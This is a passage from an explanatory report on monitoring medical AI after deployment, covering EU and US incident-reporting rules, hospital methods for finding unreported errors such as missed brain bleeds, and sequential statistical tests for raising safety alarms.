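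When the regulator receives a voluntary report, it must make sure the manufacturer learns about it without delay. The manufacturer must then submit its own incident report or explain why the event was not a serious incident. If the regulator disagrees with the explanation, it can require a report. A radiologist who sends a well-documented missed bleed to the regulator can therefore force the manufacturer to respond, which a comment in the manufacturer's feedback box might not do.

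Some hospitals build their own AI. Article 5 exempts a device from most of the regulation, including the duty to report serious incidents, if a health institution makes it and uses it only internally. Among other conditions, the hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. It must also review experience from clinical use, correct problems and give the regulator information on request. Member states can require more information and inspect the hospital. Without such national rules, a regulator might never learn of a dangerous error in a hospital's own bleed detector, and another hospital that had built a similar tool would have no warning.

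### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. The head-scan tool would qualify as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for such products to August 2, 2028, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. Until then, vendors' monitoring duties come mainly from the device regulation.

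As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires providers (here, vendors) to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, they must also examine how it interacts with other AI systems. Device manufacturers can include this work in their existing surveillance plan. Article 72 overlaps heavily with Article 83, so it may add little in practice for a vendor that already measures its tool's errors.

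Article 26 could change more, because it applies to deployers, the organizations that use the AI. A hospital would have to:

- follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system;
- monitor how it works and, where relevant, send the vendor information;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed;
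- immediately tell the vendor, and then the authorities, about a serious incident.

The last duty covers only actual harm, such as a death or serious harm to health. A bleed that the radiologist caught in time would not count, so the AI Act is narrower here than the device regulation. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when a hospital sees one dangerous miss every four years, because the hospital could delete the record of the first miss before a second one made staff suspicious.

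Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires vendors to report serious incidents. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits these reports to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so vendors don't have to report the same injury twice. If the head-scan tool missed a bleed and a patient was disabled as a result, the vendor would report it under the device regulation. If the tool missed far more bleeds in one ethnic group, the vendor might also have to report possible discrimination under the AI Act. The Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025.

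Article 26 does not repeat this limit, so hospitals would apparently still have to tell vendors about injuries. That would fill part of the gap in the device regulation. But the AI Act as adopted exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A tool installed in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

### The December 2025 reform proposal

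In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulation. The proposal would give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report some serious incidents and let them update their periodic safety reports less often. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act covering products that are exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements, including Articles 26 and 72. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text.

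A longer deadline would give manufacturers time to obtain logs and send a more useful first report. It would also match the 30 days that US rules allow. But manufacturers can already send an incomplete report and add to it later, so they can meet the current deadline without guessing. In 15 more days, the head-scan tool would process about 41,000 scans, and the faulty version would make about two more dangerous misses.

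Those two misses matter, but late reports are a smaller problem than reports that are never filed. At a reporting rate of 6%, the vendor hears about a dangerous miss roughly once every four months, and keeping the 15-day limit would do little to shorten that delay. The longer deadline would matter more for a fault that hospitals notice quickly, when an early warning could protect many patients.

There is a similar case for requiring fewer periodic reports. Writing a report does not by itself reveal new errors, and a small company might use the time better by checking more scans. But the report is one of the few documents that show a notified body both the incidents and the amount of use. If reports were due every two years instead of every year, the faulty update could cause 100 dangerous misses between reports instead of 50. Less frequent reporting would be easier to justify for vendors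 that continuously compare their tools' outputs with diagnoses and share the results.

Moving devices within the AI Act would spare vendors some overlapping paperwork, but it would also remove the hospital duties in Article 26, which have no equivalent in the device regulation. The Parliament and Council could prevent this by amending the device regulation to require hospitals to keep logs and inform vendors.

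### EUDAMED and public access

The device regulation requires one electronic system for incident reports, trend reports and safety notices. This is the vigilance part of EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database. Its use becomes mandatory six months after the Commission publishes a notice that it works. The first four parts of EUDAMED became mandatory on May 28, 2026, but the vigilance part was not among them. Under the Commission's draft guidance, manufacturers should send trend reports through national systems until the vigilance part becomes mandatory.

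Separate national systems make rare software faults harder to find. If the tool's three reported misses a year went to regulators in three different countries, each would see only one a year. Once the shared system is in use, Article 90 requires the Commission to monitor the system's data for patterns that may reveal new risks. Regulators in all member states will have access to the data, and each notified body will see the information on devices it certified.

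The public will be able to read the safety notices, but a manufacturer issues one only after it has decided to act. Article 92 gives the public and health professionals only "appropriate levels of access" to the rest of the system, which does not guarantee that they can read individual incident reports. Independent researchers may therefore be unable to search European reports for an unrecognized fault, as they can in MAUDE.

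### US and EU duties compared

The deadlines in the table are for manufacturers, unless it names someone else.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Review of complaints and feedback, with more for some products | Active collection of data on every device |
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if unanticipated |
| Fault without serious harm | 30 days if serious harm is likely if it happens again | 15 days if it might have led to serious harm |
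| Urgent threat to public health | 5 work days | 2 days |
| Rise in non-serious incidents | No separate trend report | Trend report if the rise is significant and may create an unacceptable risk |
| Safety correction | Report within 10 working days of starting | Report in advance, unless urgent |
| Hospitals | Report deaths and serious injuries within 10 work days | National law decides; AI Act duties from August 2028 |
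| Public access | Individual reports in MAUDE | Safety notices, with no guaranteed access to individual reports |

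## How can a hospital find errors that nobody reports?

Reporting rules apply only to errors that somebody has noticed. A hospital has to search for the others, and it already holds most of the evidence in its scans, radiologists' reports and treatment records. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools for health care had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to a Stanford policy brief by Cheuy, Na and colleagues, many radiology tools run with little monitoring, so clinicians must work out for themselves which outputs to trust.

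### Searching patient records

Hospitals were searching records for unreported harm long before they used AI. One method uses a trigger tool, which is a list of clues that a patient may have been harmed, such as an abnormal laboratory result, a dose of an antidote, or an order to stop a drug. Nurses or pharmacists look for these clues in a sample of completed records. When they find one, they read further to determine whether harm occurred, and a physician checks their conclusion.

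Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, compared the Global Trigger Tool with two common methods of detecting adverse events, using the same 795 records of patients admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004.

| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all 393 events |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 90% |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
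| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 1% |

The trigger tool found about ten times as many events as the search of discharge codes, and almost 90 times as many as staff had reported. All three hospitals had well-established safety programs, so poor organization is unlikely to explain why staff made only four reports. At one hospital, a separate team reviewed everything known about the patients, and the trigger tool identified 94.9% of those who had suffered an adverse event according to that review. However, the tool could find only documented harm, and the study left out near misses because it counted only physical injuries.

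A standard trigger tool might find a patient whose bleed grew but miss the software's part in it, so a hospital would need a trigger that also uses the AI tool's log. For example, it could list every patient whose scan the AI tool cleared and who, within seven days, had brain surgery, moved to intensive care or had a second scan that showed a bleed. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, health systems already use electronic triggers to find diagnostic errors, for instance among patients who return unexpectedly to the emergency department.

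Many records flagged by such triggers contain no error. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, reviewers confirmed a missed opportunity to diagnose in 39 of 82 records flagged by a trigger for dizziness, and in 31 of 104 flagged by a trigger for abdominal pain. A machine-learning model that sorted the flagged records raised the confirmed share to over 90% for both, but it also discarded 3 of the 39 dizziness errors and 5 of the 31 abdominal pain errors. The model is therefore useful for studying common errors but poorly suited to a hospital that may see a single dangerous miss in four years.

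A hospital can find bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed by checking whether patients later came back sicker and needed treatment. This method cannot find errors that did no harm, and it misses patients who go to another hospital or die at home. Of the faulty update's 50 dangerous misses a year, it would find few beyond the 10 that cause injury.

The rate of returns is also a poor measure of harm unless someone reads the records. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 117,065 scans from before and after care sites introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The share of scans followed by a repeat scan within seven days rose from 0.96% to 1.51%. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, so the change in patients may explain the increase in repeat scans.

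### Why the drug precedent is hard to copy

The FDA's Sentinel system searches for drug harm nationwide. Congress called for such a system in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format, run analysis programs that the FDA sends them, and return summary results. Insurance claims show who filled a prescription and who later went to the hospital, so the FDA can calculate a rate of harm instead of counting reports. When reports of bleeding surged after the approval of dabigatran, a blood thinner, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users with people starting warfarin, an older drug. It found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran, although a later FDA study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the digestive tract.

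The same method needs a record of which patients were exposed to the AI. An insurance claim for a head scan lists the procedure, date and diagnosis. It rarely shows that software sorted the scan, and almost never shows whether the software flagged or cleared it. A few AI tools have their own billing codes, but these show only that a hospital billed for the tool.

If analysts instead compared patients from before and after each hospital installed an update, ordinary variation would hide the effect of rare errors. At the veterans' rate of 2.7%, the head-scan tool's million scans a year would include 27,000 bleeds. If 10% of those patients deteriorate regardless of the software, that is 2,700 patients a year, and chance alone would change that number by about 100 in either direction, while the faulty update adds 8 injuries. A network like Sentinel could help much more if hospitals added the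 AI tool's output and version to the shared data.

### Random audits

In a random audit, radiologists reread a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output or the original report. The audit can find any error that a second reader would recognize, including bleeds that both the tool and the first radiologist missed. It covers more kinds of error than any other method in routine use.

An audit has to reread many scans to find rare errors. If the 200 hospitals together reread 1% of the year's million scans, or 10,000, and the faulty version makes 50 dangerous misses a year, the audit would find 0.5 misses on average. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. With the accepted version, which makes 10 misses a year, the chance is about 10%. As in tests before release, a 95% chance of finding a miss from the faulty version requires 60,000 scans. At five minutes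 each, rereading them would take radiologists 5,000 hours, so audits are better suited to common errors than rare ones.

### Comparing the tool's output with the final report

Because radiologists read every scan anyway, the hospital can compare the tool's output with the final report and list the disagreements. Reports are free text, so the hospital must first determine whether each one describes a bleed. Several hospital groups have recently used large language models for this.

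Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, used the language model GPT-4o to read a year of head-scan reports. After they excluded uncertain cases and bleeding after surgery, 48,208 scans remained, including 3,136 with a bleed. The detector had found 81.5% of the bleeds, compared with 93.6% in the data behind its FDA clearance. It found 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 millimeters but only 75.2% of small ones. Published tests would not have predicted the overall rate of 81.5%, since *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pooled 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5%.

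Part of the gap may come from the language model. In a test on 100 reports, GPT-4o's specificity was 97%, so it wrongly extracted a finding from about 3% of the reports without it. This 3% error rate covers bleeds and their subtypes together. If it also applied to whether a scan showed any bleed, GPT-4o would have wrongly extracted a bleed for about 1,350 of the 45,072 scans without one. The detector would have found no bleed on nearly all of these scans, so they would have counted as misses. The study found only about 580 misses, so the true error rate must have been lower than 3%. But even an error rate of 0.5% would account for about 220 of the 580, and correcting for it would raise the detector's sensitivity to about 88%.

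Radiology reports can also be unclear to human readers. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, ran nine language models on the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mainly those where the models' consensus disagreed with the bleed detector. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, for example because the report said only that nothing had changed. The language models also often mistook bruises on the scalp for bleeding inside the skull. Combining several models was more consistent than using GPT-4o alone.

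The scans a project checks determine which errors it can find. Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* describes a project that used a language model to monitor a bleed detector at 37 US radiology practices. Flanders and colleagues report that the project covered 332,809 scans and that the researchers checked 200 by hand, all of which the detector had flagged. Such a sample can reveal false alarms and their causes, but it can't reveal missed bleeds because it contains no scans that the detector cleared.

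For the head-scan tool, it is useful to list scans that the tool cleared but whose reports seem to describe a bleed. Suppose a filter lists 20,000 such scans a year, most of them because of misread or ambiguous reports, and the list includes 40 of the 50 dangerous misses. If radiologists review a random half of the list, they find about 20 misses, compared with 0.5 from the same number of reviews in the random audit. Across 200 hospitals, this is about one scan per hospital per week. The hospitals would have to pool their results, because each would find a miss only once in ten years.

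The filter leaves out 10 dangerous misses. In some, the language model failed to detect the bleed in the report. In others, the radiologist overlooked the bleed on the scan, so the report matches the tool's result.

Reviewing clinician overrides is a quicker way to make the same comparison. An override occurs when a clinician rejects or changes the tool's output, for instance by moving a cleared scan to the top of the list. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) suggests that manufacturers investigate frequent overrides even when the model seems to be performing as expected. An override can reveal an error within minutes, but only if the clinician recognizes the error. This method also depends on clinicians recording their overrides, and Flanders and colleagues note that radiologists often resist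 requests to verify AI results as they work.

An override does not show who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* found that in 1.7% of the scans with an AI result, the AI reported a lung clot and the radiologist did not. Presumably, some were false alarms and others were clots the radiologist had missed. A third reader has to look at the images to tell them apart.

### Estimating the total from a mixed sample

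A list of disagreements is a good place to look for errors, but an error rate calculated from it can be misleading. Suppose the hospitals review 10,000 scans from the filter's list and another 10,000 chosen at random from the 980,000 not on it. They find 20 dangerous misses in the first sample and none in the other sample. Dividing 20 misses by 20,000 reviews gives one per 1,000 scans, or 1,000 a year, which is twenty times the true number.

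To correct this, analysts give each reviewed scan a weight equal to the number of scans it represents:

estimated total = Σ (scans in group ÷ scans reviewed in group) × misses found in group

| Group | Scans | Reviewed | Weight | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the filter's list | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Not on the list | 980,000 | 10,000 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | | 20 | 40 |

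The correct total is 50. In about nine years out of ten, the random part contains no miss and the estimate is close to 40. In the remaining years it usually contains one, which adds 98 and raises the estimate to about 138. The estimates average 50, but any single year's estimate is rough. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 10,000 random scans is compatible with up to 294 misses among the 980,000.

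The random part is worth keeping, even though its result is unstable and the list is more productive, because it can reveal a rise in misses outside the list. Suppose a new scanner model produces images on which the tool and the radiologists both overlook a certain kind of bleed, and the misses outside the list rise from 10 to 500 a year. The list still contains 40 misses, so targeted reviews still find about 20. The random part would now contain about 5, and the chance that it contains at least one is over 99%.

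*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* makes the same recommendation for AI systems that grade other AI systems. It advises clinicians to review a random sample of the outputs that no one flagged, and of those on which the two systems agreed, because both systems may have made the same error. Hospitals should also decide in advance how many misses justify action, and investigate each confirmed miss.

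### Rerunning old scans after an update

After an update, the vendor or hospital can run both versions of the software on stored scans with known diagnoses. In a set of 500 bleeds, the faulty version would miss about one on average and the accepted version 0.2, which is too small a difference to be convincing. But the 200 hospitals' archives hold about 27,000 bleeds from the past year. The accepted version would miss about 10 of those and the faulty one about 50, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Radiologists would need to review only the scans on which the two versions disagree.

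Comparing the old and new versions of an AI on archived images is the cheapest way to catch a bad update, and it can work before the update is used on any patient. Hospitals must keep the original images, and the vendor must make both versions available. Like the test sets used before release, the archives contain no images from newer scanners. Generative AI can give different answers to the same case, so each case also needs several runs.

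Silent mode, in which the new version processes current scans but clinicians do not see its results, covers some of these gaps. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes free software, now installed at six Canadian institutions, that runs imaging AI inside a hospital's own systems. One heart-imaging model on the platform was evaluated in silent mode before clinicians saw its output, and monitoring continued afterward. The platform also records the model version with clinicians' feedback, so staff can separate complaints about an old version from those about a new one.

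### Watching for drift

Drift monitoring tracks the tool's inputs and outputs, such as the mix of scanners, the share of scans it flags and the number it fails to process. This monitoring needs no diagnoses and can run every day. If the head-scan tool stopped flagging anything, staff could find out within hours.

Rare errors barely affect these totals. The faulty update removes about 40 correct flags a year from roughly 27,000, while chance moves the yearly total by more than 300. Drift monitoring is more useful for deciding where to look. In the project at 37 practices, the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on one manufacturer's scanners. A hospital that starts using a new scanner could therefore review more of the scans from that machine for the first few months, and give each one less weight in the overall estimate to correct for the extra reviews.

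Someone must have time to act on these findings, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the time available for reviewing outputs as part of the oversight system. IMDRF's draft notes that manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring but may depend on hospitals to collect much of the data, so a contract should specify who does what.

### AI as a reviewer of AI

Language models can read far more notes and reports than clinicians can, but how well they check an AI scribe's work depends on the kind of error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a test of eight ways of using language models to check clinical notes. The models detected added or altered facts well, but they were barely better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, even when instructed to check for completeness. They did somewhat better when they checked each fact in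 the transcript against the note. An automated review could therefore miss that a scribe left out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

Other results are also discouraging. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, language models passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested the two models on radiology reports without giving them examples of the task. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. A hospital should test the model it plans to use on its own documents, including some with deliberate omissions.

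A reviewing model's instructions affect its results as much as the choice of model does. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that rewords its instructions midyear could mistake such a rise for a sudden decline in the scribe's accuracy. To prevent this, staff can keep the instructions and model version fixed, and have the reviewer regrade the same set of old notes whenever either one changes.

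A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring*, trained five image models to check an FDA-cleared bleed detector on 2,919 scans, nearly half of which had a bleed. The detector was wrong on 592 scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of these (23%). The published figures imply that 532 of the errors were missed bleeds and that all five models also missed 117 of these. If each model had independently missed half of the 532 bleeds, all five would have missed the same bleed in only about 3% of cases. The actual share was 22%, because the models tended to miss the same faint bleeds.

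Lowering the threshold does not solve this. At least one of the five models disagreed with the detector on 45% of the scans the detector had correctly cleared. If the hospitals using the head-scan tool reviewed every cleared scan on which any model disagreed, they would read more than 400,000 scans a year and would still miss the errors that all the models shared.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a reviewer from a different model family than the system under review. That probably helps, but *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites evidence that models from different families still share errors. In the children's medicine evaluation, the language models agreed with one another more than with physicians. The evidence supports using language models to choose which cases clinicians read first, but not letting them decide alone that the remaining cases are safe.

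### When the true diagnosis is late, missing or misleading

All these methods except drift monitoring compare the AI's output with a diagnosis that the hospital treats as correct. A radiologist's report on a head scan usually arrives within hours, but confirming a cancer prediction may take years. Carey quotes researchers who consider real-time drift detection often impractical in health care because of such delays. If confirmation took 90 days, the faulty update would cause about 12 dangerous misses before the first complete results arrived. Recent months also look safer than they were, because some of their errors have not yet been found. Analysts can avoid this by giving every month the same follow-up time, for example by counting only returns within 30 days.

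Hospitals never learn the final diagnosis of some patients. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* points out that an emergency department may see 100,000 or more patients a year, too many to follow up individually. The diagnoses that hospitals never learn also tend to be the ones the tool missed. Suppose a tool finds 800 of 1,000 small bleeds. Doctors confirm all 800, because a flagged scan leads to further tests, but only half of the 200 missed bleeds are ever discovered. The hospital then counts 800 found and 100 missed, a sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%. Following up a random sample of cleared patients, for example by telephone, would give a lower but more accurate figure.

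An AI's errors can go unnoticed when clinicians follow it. In Flanders and colleagues' study, the detector was judged against radiologists' reports, but the radiologists could see its result when they dictated them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

Suppose radiologists overlook the bleed in 20% of the head-scan tool's 50 dangerous misses. A perfect comparison of the tool's results with their reports would then find 40 of the 50. If they began to trust the tool more and overlooked 60%, the comparison would find only 20, and the tool would appear twice as safe. Rereading a random sample of scans without the tool's output would expose this, as would having radiologists record their own findings before they see the tool's.

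Successful warnings can make correct predictions look wrong. Suppose software warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and 60 of them would without extra care. Staff treat the patients early and prevent 30 of those cases. Only 30 patients deteriorate, so the software seems to have been right 30% of the time instead of 60%. A bleed detector mostly avoids this problem, since treatment does not remove the bleed from the original scan.

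Counting early treatment as a correct warning does not solve the problem, because staff also treat patients after false alarms. A period in silent mode gives a cleaner measurement, but only before clinicians start using the warnings. After that, reviewers who don't know what happened next can judge whether each patient was already becoming ill when the warning appeared. Vendors also need to be careful when they update a model with hospital data, because a model trained on the outcomes of patients whom its warnings helped to save may rate similar patients as low-risk and stop warning about them.

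## How many errors justify an alarm?

Hospitals that search for dangerous misses confirm cases one at a time. If analysts wait for a full year's count before raising an alarm, the faulty update to the head-scan tool will cause 50 dangerous misses, but reacting to every unusual week will often lead them to blame a tool that is working normally. Sequential tests let analysts check data as they accumulate while limiting the chance of a false alarm. Unlike comparisons among reports, these tests need an expected number of errors, which depends on the number of scans processed and the acceptable error rate.

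### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

At the accepted rate, the tool makes an average of 10 dangerous misses a year, but the count varies by chance. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm when a count at least that high would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. If the analyst checks once, at the end of the year, the alarm requires at least 16 misses, and the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If the analyst applies the same rule to the running total every month, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year rises to about 12%.

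Because the running totals overlap, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly over the 12 looks than it would over 12 independent tests, which at 5% each would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. But it keeps growing, so an analyst who never stops looking will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable tool. Sequential tests prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at each look.

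### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War to judge batches of shells while testing as few as possible, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. The test compares two specific rates, here the accepted 10 misses a year and the failing 50. The analyst keeps a running score, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which measures how much better the failing rate explains the data. For events that occur at random times (Poisson counts), it is:

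LLR = n × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀) × t

Here n is the number of misses found, t is the time in years, λ₀ is the accepted rate and λ₁ is the failing rate. For the head-scan tool, the score is 1.61n − 40t, so each miss adds 1.61 and each day subtracts 0.11.

The analyst also chooses the chance of a false alarm, α, and the chance of overlooking the failing rate, β. With α at 5% and β at 10% (a power of 90%), Wald's limits are:

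- Raise an alarm when the score reaches ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln 18 = 2.89.
- Stop and accept the tool when the score falls to ln[β/(1 − α)] = −2.25.

The second miss triggers an alarm if it comes within 3 days of the start, the third within 18 days and the fourth within 32 days. If there are no misses in the first 21 days, the test ends and the tool passes.

Wald's approximation also gives the average time to a decision about the failing version:

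1. Misses add 50 × 1.61 = 80.5 to the score per year, and the passage of time subtracts 40. The score therefore rises by about 40.5 a year.
2. The test ends at 2.89 in 90% of cases and at −2.25 in 10%, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.38.
3. The average time is 2.38 ÷ 40.5 = 0.059 years, or about three weeks.

If hospitals find only 6% of misses, the two rates become 0.6 and 3 a year. The limits stay the same, but the score rises by only 2.43 a year, so the average time is 2.38 ÷ 2.43 = 0.98 years. The faulty version makes about 49 dangerous misses in that time, compared with 3 if hospitals find every miss.

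The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* derives these formulas, which assume that the score ends exactly on a limit. Each miss adds 1.61 at once, so the score usually overshoots the upper limit. An exact calculation gives 26 days instead of 21, and a little over 14 months instead of a year. The chance of a false alarm is also lower than planned, at about 3%.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Their proof applies only when the true rate of misses is one of the two rates the test was set up to compare. If an update raised misses to 25 a year, the test would sound an alarm less than half the time.

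### The share of misses found must stay constant

The calculation assumes that misses occur independently and that the accepted rate is correct. The assumption most likely to fail is that hospitals find a known and constant share of misses. Suppose an analyst designs the test for a share of 6%, and a new button for reporting misses then raises that share to 18%. A tool that still makes 10 misses a year would produce 1.8 reports a year on average instead of 0.6, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to more than 50%.

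A fall in the share of errors found is more dangerous. If radiologists' growing trust in the tool cuts that share from 80% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the power of a test designed for 80% falls from 90% to below 50%. Random audits can check whether the share has changed.

Counts can also change after a test. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, analysts can include events discovered late in the next test without increasing false alarms, but events that they counted and later rejected need a correction. A miss counted before a second radiologist has confirmed it could need this correction.

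### A test that needs no failing rate

Analysts often don't know how bad a fault will be. In 2011, Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published a maximized version of Wald's test, which replaces the fixed failing rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data. Its score is:

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

Here c is the number of misses found and μ is the number expected at the accepted rate. The score is 0 unless c is greater than μ. The analyst chooses the accepted rate, the chance of a false alarm and the maximum length of surveillance, measured in expected events. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* adds that the analyst must fix the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each look beforehand. EU law requires manufacturers to specify their method for detecting trends in advance, but it does not prescribe a particular test.

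The original version of the test can raise an alarm after one event. If surveillance of the head-scan tool lasted up to a year, a single miss in the first ten hours would trigger an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, recommend requiring a minimum of three to six events. Ruling out very early alarms lowers the score needed for a later one, which can make the test more powerful and faster. In one of their calculations for a doubled risk, a minimum of six events raised the power from 92.1% to 94.8% and shortened the average time to an alarm by about 6%.

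The next table applies their results to the head-scan tool. It assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm, a minimum of three misses before an alarm, and surveillance until the accepted version would have produced 10 known misses. Surveillance lasts one year if hospitals find every miss and almost 17 years if they find 6% of them.

| True rate of dangerous misses | Chance of an alarm | Average time to alarm if all are found | Average time to alarm if 6% are found |
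|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the accepted rate | 73% | 5 months | 6.8 years |
| Three times | 99% | 12 weeks | 3.9 years |
| Four times | Over 99.9% | 7 weeks | 2.2 years |
| Ten times | Over 99.9% | 12 days | 6 months |

### Charts for continuous use

Wald's test accepts a working head-scan tool after about a month and then stops, although a scanner upgrade could cause a fault in the second month. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, continues indefinitely. It updates a score after every case:

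Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

A miss adds ln(λ₁/λ₀), again 1.61, to the score, and every other scan subtracts about 0.00004. It therefore takes about 40,000 scans without a miss to cancel one miss. The score can't fall below zero, so years of good performance can't offset a new fault. The analyst raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit, h.

Even a stable tool will eventually cross this limit, so the analyst chooses h according to how often false alarms are tolerable. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, studied 6,994 heart operations at one British center. With a limit of 4.5, a false alarm would occur about once in 9,600 patients, or every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the alarm would come after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up the difference between predicted and observed deaths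 would need 485 patients.

Their chart adjusts the score for each patient's risk before surgery. Without this adjustment, one experienced surgeon seemed to have too many deaths, but the alarm disappeared once the chart accounted for that surgeon's sicker patients. A head-scan tool needs a similar correction. If hospitals start using it on more emergency patients, there will be more bleeds per 1,000 scans, and the tool will miss more of them even if it hasn't become less accurate. The expected number of misses should therefore depend on the number of bleeds, not only the number of scans.

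### Weekly monitoring of vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink has used sequential tests in routine surveillance since 2005. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes it as a collaboration, begun in 1990, between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health care organizations. Like the FDA's Sentinel system, it searches health records instead of waiting for spontaneous reports.

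*Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes weekly monitoring of 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million members of eight health plans. It mainly compared outcomes in the first three weeks after a dose with those in the following three. By late June 2021, 6.2 million members had been vaccinated and none of the outcomes had met the criteria for a signal, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service.

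However, mRNA vaccines can cause heart inflammation, mainly in young men. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, individual case reports from Israel and the United States first revealed this risk, and planned analyses in the Datalink and other data sources then supported the finding. A test on everyone over 12 can easily miss a risk concentrated in one group. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, researchers applied the maximized test every month to data on 43 million people and ran separate analyses by age, vaccine type and dose.

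The Datalink's early trials also showed how a wrong baseline can mislead. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a check in which researchers expected an older whooping cough vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement. The data suggested that it caused fewer, because recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably as data collection improved. Better software for finding missed bleeds could make a hospital's baseline misleading in the same way.

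Leite (2018) identified 31 vaccine surveillance systems of this kind, most of them in the United States. Only 75% of the studies addressed other differences that could explain a result. Delays in receiving data could also make such surveillance impractical.

### DELTA and a vascular closure device

DELTA is software that applies repeated testing to medical devices. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) used it to monitor Mynx, an implant that seals the artery in the groin after a heart procedure. The study compared 73,124 Mynx patients in a national registry with similar patients who received other closure devices. Vascular complications, such as bleeding, occurred in 1.2% of Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others, a relative risk of 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78). The first alerts came within 12 months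 of monitoring, and data on another 48,992 patients confirmed them.

In a follow-up study, *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification in the CathPCI DELTA*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues tested whether surveillance could have found the problem sooner. They added records from the previous 18 months and repeated the analysis as if surveillance had started then, adjusting the confidence intervals at each quarterly look for repeated testing. The alert came 12 months earlier. Doctors had implanted 24,949 Mynx devices in those 12 months, which corresponds to about 117 extra complications at the measured difference in risk (1.20% against 0.73%).

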